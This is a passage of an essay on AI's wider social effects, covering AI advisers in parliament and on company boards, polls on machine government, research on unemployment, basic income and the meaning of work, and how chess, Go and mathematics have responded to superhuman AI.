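A less prominent part of the plan could shift more power. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes 83 AI assistants for individual members of parliament, which the government expected to have working by the end of 2026. They are supposed to record sessions, brief members on debates they missed and suggest replies. A member who reads out a suggested reply to a debate she missed is like the director approving a proposal she hasn't checked. If the same officials configured all 83 assistants, they could influence much of the parliament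 without anyone appointing a machine to office.

Companies have made similar announcements. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. VITAL analysed data about biotechnology companies, such as their funding and clinical trials, to judge which were likely to fail. It was not legally a director, and the firm treated it as an observer, but the human directors had agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL supported it. This gave VITAL a veto, which is much more power in practice than Diella seems to have had. The directors could still cancel the agreement whenever they liked, so they had delegated part of the decision without surrendering it.

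In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC gave an AI system called Aiden Insight a seat on its board as an observer, without a vote. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that its system, SKAI, would have a vote. A single vote rarely decides anything on a board that mostly agrees, and the humans who created the seat can presumably abolish it. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, which rules out a seat like SKAI's, but the law does not limit how often a human director may vote as software recommends.

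### What voters have said and how they have voted

Pollsters have asked much more about AI in people's jobs than about AI in government. However, the survey by Friis and Riley included administrative law judges, who are public officials that settle disputes between citizens and government agencies. Americans objected to AI in that role almost as strongly as they did to AI therapists. The survey offers little evidence about elected office, for which voters might apply a different standard.

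In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI system with access to their data. In Europe 51 per cent were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, but 69 per cent of people in Britain were against. In China 75 per cent supported the idea, and in the United States 60 per cent opposed it. The question is a poor test of support for rule by machines because it combines two proposals, so somebody who mainly wanted fewer politicians could say yes without caring who got the seats. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few respondents had much experience of the technology.

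In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses humans. Of these, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop such AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or at all. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The results show little enthusiasm for the present race, but the 64 per cent includes both people who might accept government by a machine once it was proven safe and people who would refuse it under any circumstances.

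A better poll would separate these opinions. It could ask people to suppose that an AI system had governed a similar country for ten years with better results than their own government, then ask whether they would want such a system to advise their ministers, take decisions that parliament could reverse, or take decisions that nobody could reverse. Friis and Riley's results suggest that describing good performance would raise support for the first two. Their survey was about jobs such as baker and file clerk, so we can't infer from it whether support for the third would also rise.

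In 2024, voters in at least two elections could choose a candidate who promised to give a chatbot a role in his decisions. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions, and won 327 of about 11,000 votes. The businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve", offering to vote according to policies that residents had worked out with a chatbot's help. He won 179 votes. Independent candidates usually do badly, so these results may have had as much to do with the candidates as with the chatbots. Both men would also have held the office themselves and could have ignored the chatbot once elected.

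## What happens to people who have income but no work?

Voters might be more willing to let machines take most jobs if they expected to live well without a job. Keynes doubted that people would live well without work, but he was judging mainly by the idle rich. The unemployed are weak evidence too, because they have usually lost pay and work together. If the harm comes from losing the pay, a government with enough money could repair it by sending everyone a cheque. If people miss the work itself, the cheque would leave much of the harm in place. Or the unemployed may suffer mostly because everyone around them expects them to have a job, in which case the harm might fade once hardly anyone had one.

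### Marienthal

The textile factory that had employed most of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, had closed by 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village soon afterwards and published their results in 1933. About three-quarters of its 478 families were living on unemployment payments, which were much lower than wages and eventually ran out. The villagers had all day to read and the workers' library had stopped charging, but they borrowed about half as many books as they had two years earlier. The researchers also watched people walking down the main street. Most of the men stopped at least twice, while most of the women, who still had homes to run, stopped at most once.

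Jahoda later developed these observations into a theory of the latent benefits of work, the things a job provides besides pay. She listed five: structured time, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity. She thought hobbies were a weak substitute because a job provides these benefits even on days when the worker doesn't want them. For example, someone who feels low can skip choir practice but will probably still go to work.

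The Marienthal study can't show that the villagers suffered from losing these benefits, because they were also very poor. The researchers sorted 100 families by how they were coping. Families they judged "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while those they judged apathetic had about 19. Perhaps more money would have kept more families unbroken, or perhaps apathetic families had less to live on because they managed their affairs worse.

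In 1938 Lazarsfeld and Philip Eisenberg reviewed more than 100 studies of unemployment during the Depression. According to Kasy and Lehner's summary in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), the review found that unemployment tended to make people apathetic rather than politically radical. If that is still true, people who lose their jobs to AI may be less likely to revolt than Jedlička expects, though extremist parties did very well in Germany in the same years.

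### The same money with and without a job

To separate the effects of work from those of pay, researchers need to give some people a job and others the same money for doing almost nothing. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this with 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, where they cannot legally work. For eight weeks, one group received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering a five-minute survey each week. Another group earned the same amount by working about three days a week, and a control group answered the survey for 50 taka. The 450 taka was enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume.

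The workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. They marked this on sheets of pictures, so they did not need to read. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that charities would use the records to provide better services.

At the start, 78 per cent of the refugees had signs of depression. Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into an index of well-being. Compared with the control group, the job raised the index by 0.21. The money alone raised it by 0.06, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Workers' symptoms of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar had symptoms 0.26 standard deviations worse than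 those who had not. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

Many of the workers valued the job enough to do it unpaid, though economists usually treat work as a burden that people accept for the sake of pay. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most turned it down and chose the unpaid work. Those who did so made up about 55 per cent of all the workers, according to the main text of the working paper, though its abstract says that 66 per cent gave up money to work.

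The experiment supports Jahoda's general idea more than her list. The job barely changed how people divided their day, and the few extra conversations took place on days when they were not working. Some workers, chosen at random, received a calendar of their shifts in advance, which should have given their time more structure, but it did not improve their well-being. The clearest sign was people's sense of their worth to their families. Men ranked themselves higher after working and, if anything, lower after receiving money without work, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Having the title of worker was not enough to maintain well-being, which fell by about 0.1 standard deviations with each day since a person last worked.

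The job was also light, part-time and useful, and the employer was kind. Someone who guts chickens for 40 hours a week might gain much less from working than these refugees did from counting their neighbours. Before the job, the refugees also had almost nothing to do, whereas people without jobs in a rich country would at least have gardens, football clubs and the internet.

### Why retirement cheers up the unemployed

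*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed people become much more satisfied with their lives when they reach retirement age, even though retirement does not restore any structure or company they missed from work. The study used a German survey that interviews the same people every year. The increase was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about twice the increase that newlyweds report, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). People who retired from a job reported no change on average.

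Hetschko and colleagues attribute this to the social norm that able-bodied adults of working age should have a job, which does not apply to pensioners. An unemployed man who retires therefore meets others' expectations again, even if his daily life stays the same. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that retirement restored life satisfaction to its level before the last spell of unemployment. They conclude that loss of identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment. A poster by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) adds that life satisfaction rose more for men, who may face more pressure to have a job. It also rose more for people who retired because of circumstances outside their control, which makes it less likely that they retired because they already felt better.

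But retirement changes more than a person's label. A pensioner no longer has to apply for jobs and be rejected, or explain himself to an official who can cut his benefits. His income may be no higher, but it is more secure. Any of these changes could make him more satisfied even if nobody had ever looked down on him.

People who retired from jobs are harder for Jahoda's theory to explain. They lost their colleagues, their timetable and their shared purpose, yet on average they were as satisfied as before. Perhaps they had found other sources of these benefits, or were glad to give up the timetable. But many of their friends were retiring too, and they could take satisfaction in having finished decades of work, which a 25-year-old who has never had a job can't do.

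Unemployed people's daily moods also suggest that lost structure and company are only part of the trouble. *Happiness, Work, and Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2021) reports that unemployment makes people less satisfied with their lives but leaves their day-to-day feelings mostly unaffected. An earlier German study by Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) found a reason for this. The unemployed felt worse than employed people during similar activities, but they spent more of the day on activities that people enjoy more than working.

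### A guaranteed job in the same village

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service in Gramatneusiedl, the town that now includes Marienthal, offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Nobody had to accept, but everyone who received an offer did. Some took subsidized jobs with private employers. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they looked after children, restored furniture, tended public gardens and refurbished the local museum.

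Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme as an experiment. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, education and work history, then drew lots within each pair to decide who would start four months earlier. In February 2021, the people who had begun work scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers both the latent benefits and freedom from money worries, while those still waiting scored 0.57.

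| Part of the scale | Gain from starting earlier | Probability of a gain this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from money worries | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.09 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.06 | 16% |
| Structured time | 0.05 | 17% |

The largest gain was financial, since the jobs paid more than unemployment benefit. Average income was 392 euros a month higher in the first group than in the second. The accepted version of the study, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), gives a rise of 102 euros a month. Because income rose by either estimate, the trial, unlike the refugee experiment, doesn't separate the effects of work from those of pay. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), Kasy and Lehner write that the programme greatly improved all five latent benefits. Their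 randomised comparison supports this for recognition and perhaps for activity. Only 43 people answered the questions about these benefits, too few to tell whether the other gains are real.

Some of the improvement seems to have come before people started work. Those who were still in training and waiting for their jobs rated their social status at 0.61, compared with 0.50 among long-term unemployed people in similar towns. Starting work didn't raise it any further. If the promise of a job was enough to restore people's sense of their own status, then status depends at least partly on what others expect, not only on what a person does all day. This evidence is weak, since only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey, and the training itself may have helped.

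Neither group showed a clear difference in anxiety or depression. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that another Austrian job guarantee had no measurable short-run effect on health. A job may therefore improve how people see their place in society without making them much healthier.

### Lottery winners and people who would work anyway

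Lottery winners get money without first losing a job, and most who win enough to live on keep working, which suggests that people don't work only for pay. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) used Swedish records to compare winners with similar players who had won less. They found that winning a million kronor reduced a person's earnings by roughly 11,000 kronor a year. Americans seem to cut back more. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) found that each extra dollar of unearned income a year reduced a winning household's earnings by about 50 cents. Even so, when Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao (2004) surveyed 117 American winners, about 85 per cent had continued to work.

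Winning the lottery doesn't seem to ruin people. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish winners between 5 and 22 years after their win. Those with large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect had not worn off after a decade, but the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Other lottery studies disagree about mental health. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) cites two that found it improved and one that found it may have got worse.

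These averages mostly describe people who had both money and a job. The winners who left work are closer to the people Keynes worried about, but they chose to leave, and those who expected to be miserable at home presumably kept working. Even if the winners who left were content, we could infer little about how someone would feel after losing a job they wanted to keep to a machine.

People say much the same in surveys. In 1955 Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80 per cent of 401 employed American men said they would go on working even if they inherited enough to live comfortably. The most common reason was to keep occupied. The US General Social Survey has asked a similar question since the 1970s, and usually about 70 per cent say they would continue. These answers are hypothetical, but the behaviour of lottery winners suggests that they are roughly right. They also leave out whether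 an employer would still want them, which people with jobs rarely have to think about.

### Trials of a monthly income

Cash trials come closer to what a government might do if machines took most jobs. OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in two American states 1,000 dollars a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 others 50 dollars a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients had higher well-being in the first year but then fell back to the level of the control group. In the revised results, the payments reduced recipients' other income by about 2,000 dollars a year, a sixth of what they were given.

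Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and worked one or two fewer hours a week, as Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Basic income and labor supply*. Most of the fall may have been among younger recipients. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients under 30 were about 4 points less likely to have a job, while the payments had no clear effect on employment among older recipients. OpenResearch calls this comparison exploratory. Most American trials don't suggest that cash reduces employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review by the American Enterprise Institute, found that employment rose by 0.8 points on average across 30 randomised trials, though many of these were much smaller than OpenResearch's.

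A German trial had better results. It gave 107 people 1,200 euros a month for three years and compared them with 1,580 others. All were between 21 and 40 and lived alone when the trial began. Bohmann and colleagues found that life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25. Nearly all of the improvement in a combined measure of the three remained 18 months after the last payment. Recipients saved about a third of the money, slept more and spent more time with friends.

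The German recipients, however, kept their jobs. Bernhard and colleagues found no change in the share employed, and the working week fell by only about 1.3 hours. Bohmann and colleagues think that staying in work probably helped, since recipients kept getting its latent benefits. The trial therefore shows that more money can give people a stronger sense of purpose without any more work, but not that they would have kept that sense of purpose if they had lost their jobs.

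A related study of the American trial ruled out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations. The German and American results may differ because of who controlled the money. The American payments went to households of about three people on average, so each person had less to spend and perhaps had to negotiate over it. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so recipients there may have been freer to spend the money on changes they wanted to make. If recipients benefited because they controlled the money, a society that supported people without work might do better to pay individuals than families.

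### If few people worked

In the retirement, lottery and cash studies, most working-age adults still had jobs, so being without one was unusual. In an automated economy, a person without work would be one of many, and there is some evidence that this would help. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment lowered well-being less among British people whose partner was also unemployed or who lived in regions where many others were. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive (2004) used the results of a Swiss referendum on cutting unemployment benefits to measure how strongly each community expected people to work. Unemployed people were less satisfied in communities where that expectation was stronger.

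The villagers of Marienthal and the Rohingya refugees, though, did live among people without work, and this did not protect them. Poverty could explain this in Marienthal, but it is a less convincing explanation in the camp, where the experiment held pay constant and work still made a difference. Nobody there could fairly blame a man for having no job, since the law forbade refugees to work. Yet about two years after fleeing Myanmar, men still seemed to feel diminished by money they had not worked for. They had grown up expecting to support their families, and such an expectation may take a generation or longer to disappear.

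Kasy and Lehner point out that a benefit carries no stigma if everyone receives it, because receiving it is no sign of failure. But paying everyone would remove only the shame of receiving the benefit. Someone who felt he ought to earn a living might still feel that way if all his neighbours got the same cheque. Kasy and Lehner suggest combining a basic income, for security and freedom, with guaranteed jobs for people who lack the contact and recognition that work provides. Those jobs would be harder to arrange if machines could do them better. The refugees who counted their neighbours believed that charities needed their records, and they might have felt differently if a camera had already done the counting.

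The cash trials were also temporary. Giving up a career for three years of payments would be rash, so the trials probably understate how many people would stop working if the income were permanent. They may also overstate how content people would be, because anyone who disliked working less could go back to work.

The three explanations of the harm lead to different expectations. If lost pay is the whole problem, people with a secure income should be content soon after their jobs go. If people need the latent benefits of work, many will remain unhappy, however rich they are and however many others are in the same position, unless something else gets them out of the house and makes them useful to other people. If the trouble is the expectation that adults should work, the first people to lose their jobs will suffer most, and their grandchildren may not mind having no job. The few who still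 have jobs by then might seem odd, or they might become an envied aristocracy.

### A trial with whole towns

Giving money to scattered individuals can't test what happens when the norm of working changes, because their neighbours go on working. A better trial would change how many people in a town have jobs. Suppose researchers found 24 similar towns with 1,000 working-age adults each and offered people 30,000 euros a year for five years if they gave up paid work. In 12 of the towns, one adult in 20, chosen at random, would get the offer. In the other 12, everyone would. Half the towns in each group would also organise unpaid activities, such as restoring footpaths or running a theatre, with fixed hours and a team that noticed when somebody was missing.

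The researchers would compare everyone who received an offer, including those who refused it, with similar people in towns without one. If most people accepted, the possible causes of harm would lead to different results.

| Cause of the harm | Few stop working, no activities | Few stop working, with activities | Most stop working, no activities | Most stop working, with activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
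| Lost pay | Little harm | Little harm | Little harm | Little harm |
| Lost latent benefits | Harm | Little harm | Harm | Little harm |
| Breaking a social norm | Harm | Harm | Less harm | Less harm |

If everyone accepted, the payments would come to about 378 million euros a year, or 1.9 billion over the five years. The results might be hard to interpret. People in the towns would watch the same television as the rest of the country and have relatives with jobs elsewhere, so the norm might hardly weaken. Neighbours might also see restoring a footpath as work, so doing it would reduce the shame as well as fill the day. Judging by the lottery winners, many people would refuse the money.

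Researchers could more cheaply study places where most people have already stopped working. As Spain closed the coal mines of Asturias from the 1990s on, it retired thousands of miners early, many in their forties, on generous pensions. Comparing them with men who retired at the same age in towns where everyone else still worked would help show how much the company of other retired people matters. But the miners had done hard and dangerous work that their neighbours respected, so their children, who grew up after the mines had closed, would be a better guide to a society in which most people never have a job, though many of them moved away to find work.

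## Purpose and dignity when machines do everything better

Someone who loses a job to a machine can still look for other ways to be useful, such as coaching a children's football team or visiting a sick neighbour. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024), a philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, asks what people would do if machines were better at those things too. He assumes that people have built superintelligence safely, governed it wisely and become very rich. The remaining problem is that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality".

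### Redundant at work, then at home

In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all the paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In deep redundancy, those reasons weaken too. Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* gives two of the book's examples. Tiny robots could keep people's muscles in condition while they sleep, so nobody would need to go for a run, and AI could edit new knowledge directly into people's brains, so nobody would need to study.

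Bostrom thinks the loss of jobs alone is a relatively superficial problem. He wants a leisure culture in which people learn to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation, and he describes historical societies that had something like it. German evidence gives his view some support, since people who retired from a job were on average as satisfied as before. But pensioners can still be useful to their families, and deep redundancy would threaten that too.

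Parenting is the hardest case. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that is "flawed in all the right ways" and would raise a child better than her parents could. A man who insists on growing his own roses when a machine would grow better ones harms nobody, but if he insists on raising his daughter himself, she gets a worse upbringing than the nanny would give her, much as passengers are less safe when a driver won't let a safer machine drive.

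The example assumes, though, that a machine could provide everything the daughter wants. A machine might take over the homework and detect early signs of illness, but if she wants her father at the school play, even a better spectator couldn't replace him. Parents would still have something to do that matters, though perhaps not enough of it. The writer Calum Chace points out that parenting could fill only a small part of a life that medicine had made very long.

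Bostrom is still optimistic. He expects people in such a world to have intense experiences of beauty, and thinks AI could give them "artificial purpose" by designing challenges for them. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning poses a problem for him, because it requires people to produce something of value and not merely enjoy it. Bostrom replies that a virtuous person could love and appreciate the good around her, and asks why that isn't enough. That may well make her life seem worthwhile to her, but it gives her no purpose, because nothing depends on her appreciation. Hammerton also objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

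### What makes something an achievement

People can lose a sense of achievement long before machines do everything, and without losing their jobs. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, name four things that usually make an achievement greater:

- the value of the result
- how far the person brought it about, and not luck
- what it cost her in effort, time or training
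- whether she did it voluntarily

They don't treat any of these as decisive. Mozart may have needed less effort to write an opera than a lesser composer would, and someone forced to run a marathon at gunpoint has still run it.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to weaken the first three. A worker who plans what a machine will do loses least, as the hospital manager did when she still corrected the roster software's drafts. A technician who only keeps the software running is more like the road crew at a concert, who make the performance possible but don't perform. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm loses most. He may be exhausted by evening, but he has contributed no judgment. Even supervisors can lose some of the credit. The designers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, didn't choose its moves, and some of the moves surprised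 them.

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) objects that automation may close off some kinds of achievement without reducing people's chances of achievement overall, because they might find new ones. Photography ruined many painters of miniature portraits, for example, but it also allowed others to become great photographers. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, in his reply *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, also accepts that automation threatens the value of work but thinks the idea of a "gap" rests on ambiguities. Both replies are good as long as people are better than machines at some of the new work. If machines were better at all of it, employers would give them the new tasks too.

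### Choosing to make things difficult

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but she chooses to use clubs because she wants to play golf. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supplied everything anyone needed, and concluded that people there would spend their time playing games. John Danaher, Nyholm's co-author, defended a similar future in *Automation and Utopia* (2019).

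A machine that gets the ball into the hole more efficiently can't make this kind of effort redundant, just as helicopters haven't made mountaineering pointless. Games also do fairly well by Danaher and Nyholm's standards, because a player can succeed through skill, after years of practice, at something she freely chose. The result is worth little to the rest of the world, but Danaher and Nyholm still count Lee's 18 world titles as achievements because the titles showed excellence.

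Danaher and Nyholm also say that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A surgeon who operated with one hand tied behind her back would deserve to lose her licence. Yet games consist largely of arbitrary difficulty. Presumably the difference is that the surgeon's patient needs the operation to succeed, whereas nobody needs the golf ball to be in the hole. That explains why games can be worthwhile, but it also means they can replace work only for people who don't mind that nothing else is at stake. Suits himself was uneasy about this. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of utopia decide that a life of games is scarcely worth living, and begin to persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by machines.

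Amodei is less worried. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he argued that a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys swimming, video games and cycling up mountains, although other people are far better at them. He thought meaning came mostly from relationships, and that anyone who wanted to accomplish something could still spend years on a hard project with no economic value. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) still holds this view but warns that society will have to stop tying people's sense of worth to the economic value they produce, and that it may handle the change badly.

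Zhou read the earlier essay and felt only "I don't want this." He took it to describe a world where AI does everything essential and people enjoy the benefits under loving, paternalistic machines. His complaint is about being unnecessary, which Amodei's argument doesn't really address. The second-best nurse on a ward can be happy that a colleague is better because she knows patients would suffer if she stayed at home. If a machine could do her whole job, that would no longer be true. The Rohingya men's apparent discomfort with money they hadn't worked for also suggests that the link Amodei wants to break is strong.

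### Chess and Go after the machines won

Computers have been better than people at chess for a generation. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a program on a phone can beat anyone. People kept playing anyway, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts were surely idle, and the pandemic and a popular television drama, *The Queen's Gambit*, had brought in a lot of newcomers. Still, people evidently play chess for reasons other than the hope of being the strongest player on Earth.

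Most chess players never had that hope. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A respectable club player might be rated 1,600, and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is rated about 2,840. The club player should expect less than one point from a thousand games against Carlsen. If the best program is 800 points stronger than Carlsen, which is a guess, Carlsen should expect about one point from a hundred games against it. So the club player was already further behind Carlsen than Carlsen is behind the machine, and still enjoyed chess. This supports Amodei's argument about most people, but not about the few who had been at the top.

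Lee Sedol had been a top Go player when he lost to AlphaGo four games to one. He later announced his retirement from professional Go, in November 2019. Danaher and Nyholm report him saying that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top, because he could no longer compete with the machines. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game. He was 36 when he retired and had fallen out with South Korea's professional Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. Most other professionals kept playing, and many of them now train with programs stronger than the one that beat Lee.

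The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo's success. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) found this by examining more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and those moves became better.

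This is good news for anyone who fears people will stop trying once a machine is better. But because the researchers used a program to judge the moves, players who had memorised a program's favourite openings would also score well. Research by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was largest early in the game, where memory helps most, which is somewhat consistent with memorisation. Players who improve by studying a machine still make their own decisions, though perhaps with less of the originality Lee valued.

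Competitive games between people survive partly because machines can be kept out. Tournament organisers search players for phones and delay broadcasts of the moves, and websites close the accounts of people who use a program to cheat. Fans support these rules because they want to know which person will win, even if an engine could play better than both.

### A theorem needs proving only once

Mathematicians can't exclude machines in the same way. If an AI company publishes a proof, the problem is solved for everyone, including somebody who has been working on it for ten years. Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*, describes a lecture given to an international congress in July by Terence Tao, probably the world's best-known mathematician. Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and said that mathematicians needed to ask why they did mathematics at all. On 8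 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases.

The reaction included much grief. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students and researchers at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They interrupted him with questions on every slide.

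On 11 September, Tao (2026) announced a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its central charge, that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". The medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They compare famous problems to landmarks, according to the Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), because whoever solved one had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then explain and simplify that idea for years, until students could learn it. Students also need problems to practise on. If AI produces correct answers in large numbers, mathematicians might therefore have more theorems but less understanding, and fewer people might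 be able to acquire it.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the responses, predicts that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Groups of mathematicians could work out what a machine's proof means, as they have with difficult human proofs.

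Nguyen's answer may preserve the understanding, but it doesn't restore the chance to be first. Tao, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, has compared the use of good open problems to mining a non-renewable resource. He says even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians may respond by hiding their best ideas. The desire to be first caused trouble before AI too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing what he considered his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of his last slide at a conference. He hoped a younger mathematician would write up the proof, but later realised that claiming the result had removed anybody else's reason to do so.

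Understanding, on the other hand, can be had more than once. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, remembers trying at about 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. He began with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had settled that case two centuries earlier. He wrote out the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps:

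| | |
|---|---|
| **Cubes** | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| **Gaps** | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| **Gaps between the gaps** | 12, 18, 24 |
| **Gaps again** | 6, 6 |

The sixes go on for ever, and Gowers found that the same thing happens with any power *n*, where the final constant is *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). This was already well known and didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but finding it helped him understand the topic much better when teachers later covered it. He got this benefit without being first or being useful to anybody, and he might not have got it if he had asked a machine for the answer.

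A mathematician who wants to understand something can work it out without looking at the solution, as people do with crosswords. How well that works depends on why she took up the subject. Gowers thinks some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He is closer to the second kind, and he declined to sign the letter partly because he didn't want to suggest that they were wrong. AI also removed one of the main reasons for his own group's work. The group, in Cambridge, had studied how people find proofs in order to teach computers to do it, but language models became able to find proofs without that help.

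In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) agrees that mathematicians have no single goal, and adds that some think of the subject as play or poetry. He imagines a machine that proves theorems, asks good questions and explains its results beautifully. He says people would still have to understand the mathematics themselves, so the world would need human mathematicians more than ever. That follows only if people want to understand it. A hospital may need a statistical method to work without needing anyone on its staff to understand it.

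Other mathematicians have proposed changing what their profession rewards. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) would give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show why someone would think of an idea. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want to replace an "ownership culture" built on credit for being first with one that values judgment and deep understanding. Explaining ideas might be the next thing machines do better, and Litt warns against simply rewarding whatever machines are still bad at, because universities change much more slowly than machines do.

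In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) thinks mathematicians should be willing to change which achievements they value, just as appraisers would lower the price of gold if somebody invented alchemy. He argues that the value of mathematics lies in people's engagement with it, and that machines can't decide what matters to people. This is close to Suits's answer, since a community that chooses its own difficulties need never run out of them. Braverman also argues that society will need large numbers of mathematically trained people to keep machines under human control. That would give mathematicians a practical purpose, provided they can still catch the machines' mistakes.

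These writers are successful and unusually outspoken, so they tell us little about the average mathematician. Age probably matters a great deal. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career, though he wants to protect the field from irreversible damage. A professor who has been proving theorems for thirty years can enjoy the tool more easily than the students in Ono's audience, who had been hoping to prove their first.

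### Worth without usefulness

If a machine solves the problem a mathematician has worked on for years, she may lose her purpose even though no one has treated her badly. Whether she also loses dignity depends on what gives people dignity. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price, meaning that something of equal value can replace it, or a dignity, meaning that nothing can. He said that skill and diligence in work have a market price, but that human beings have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral principles, whether or not they are useful.

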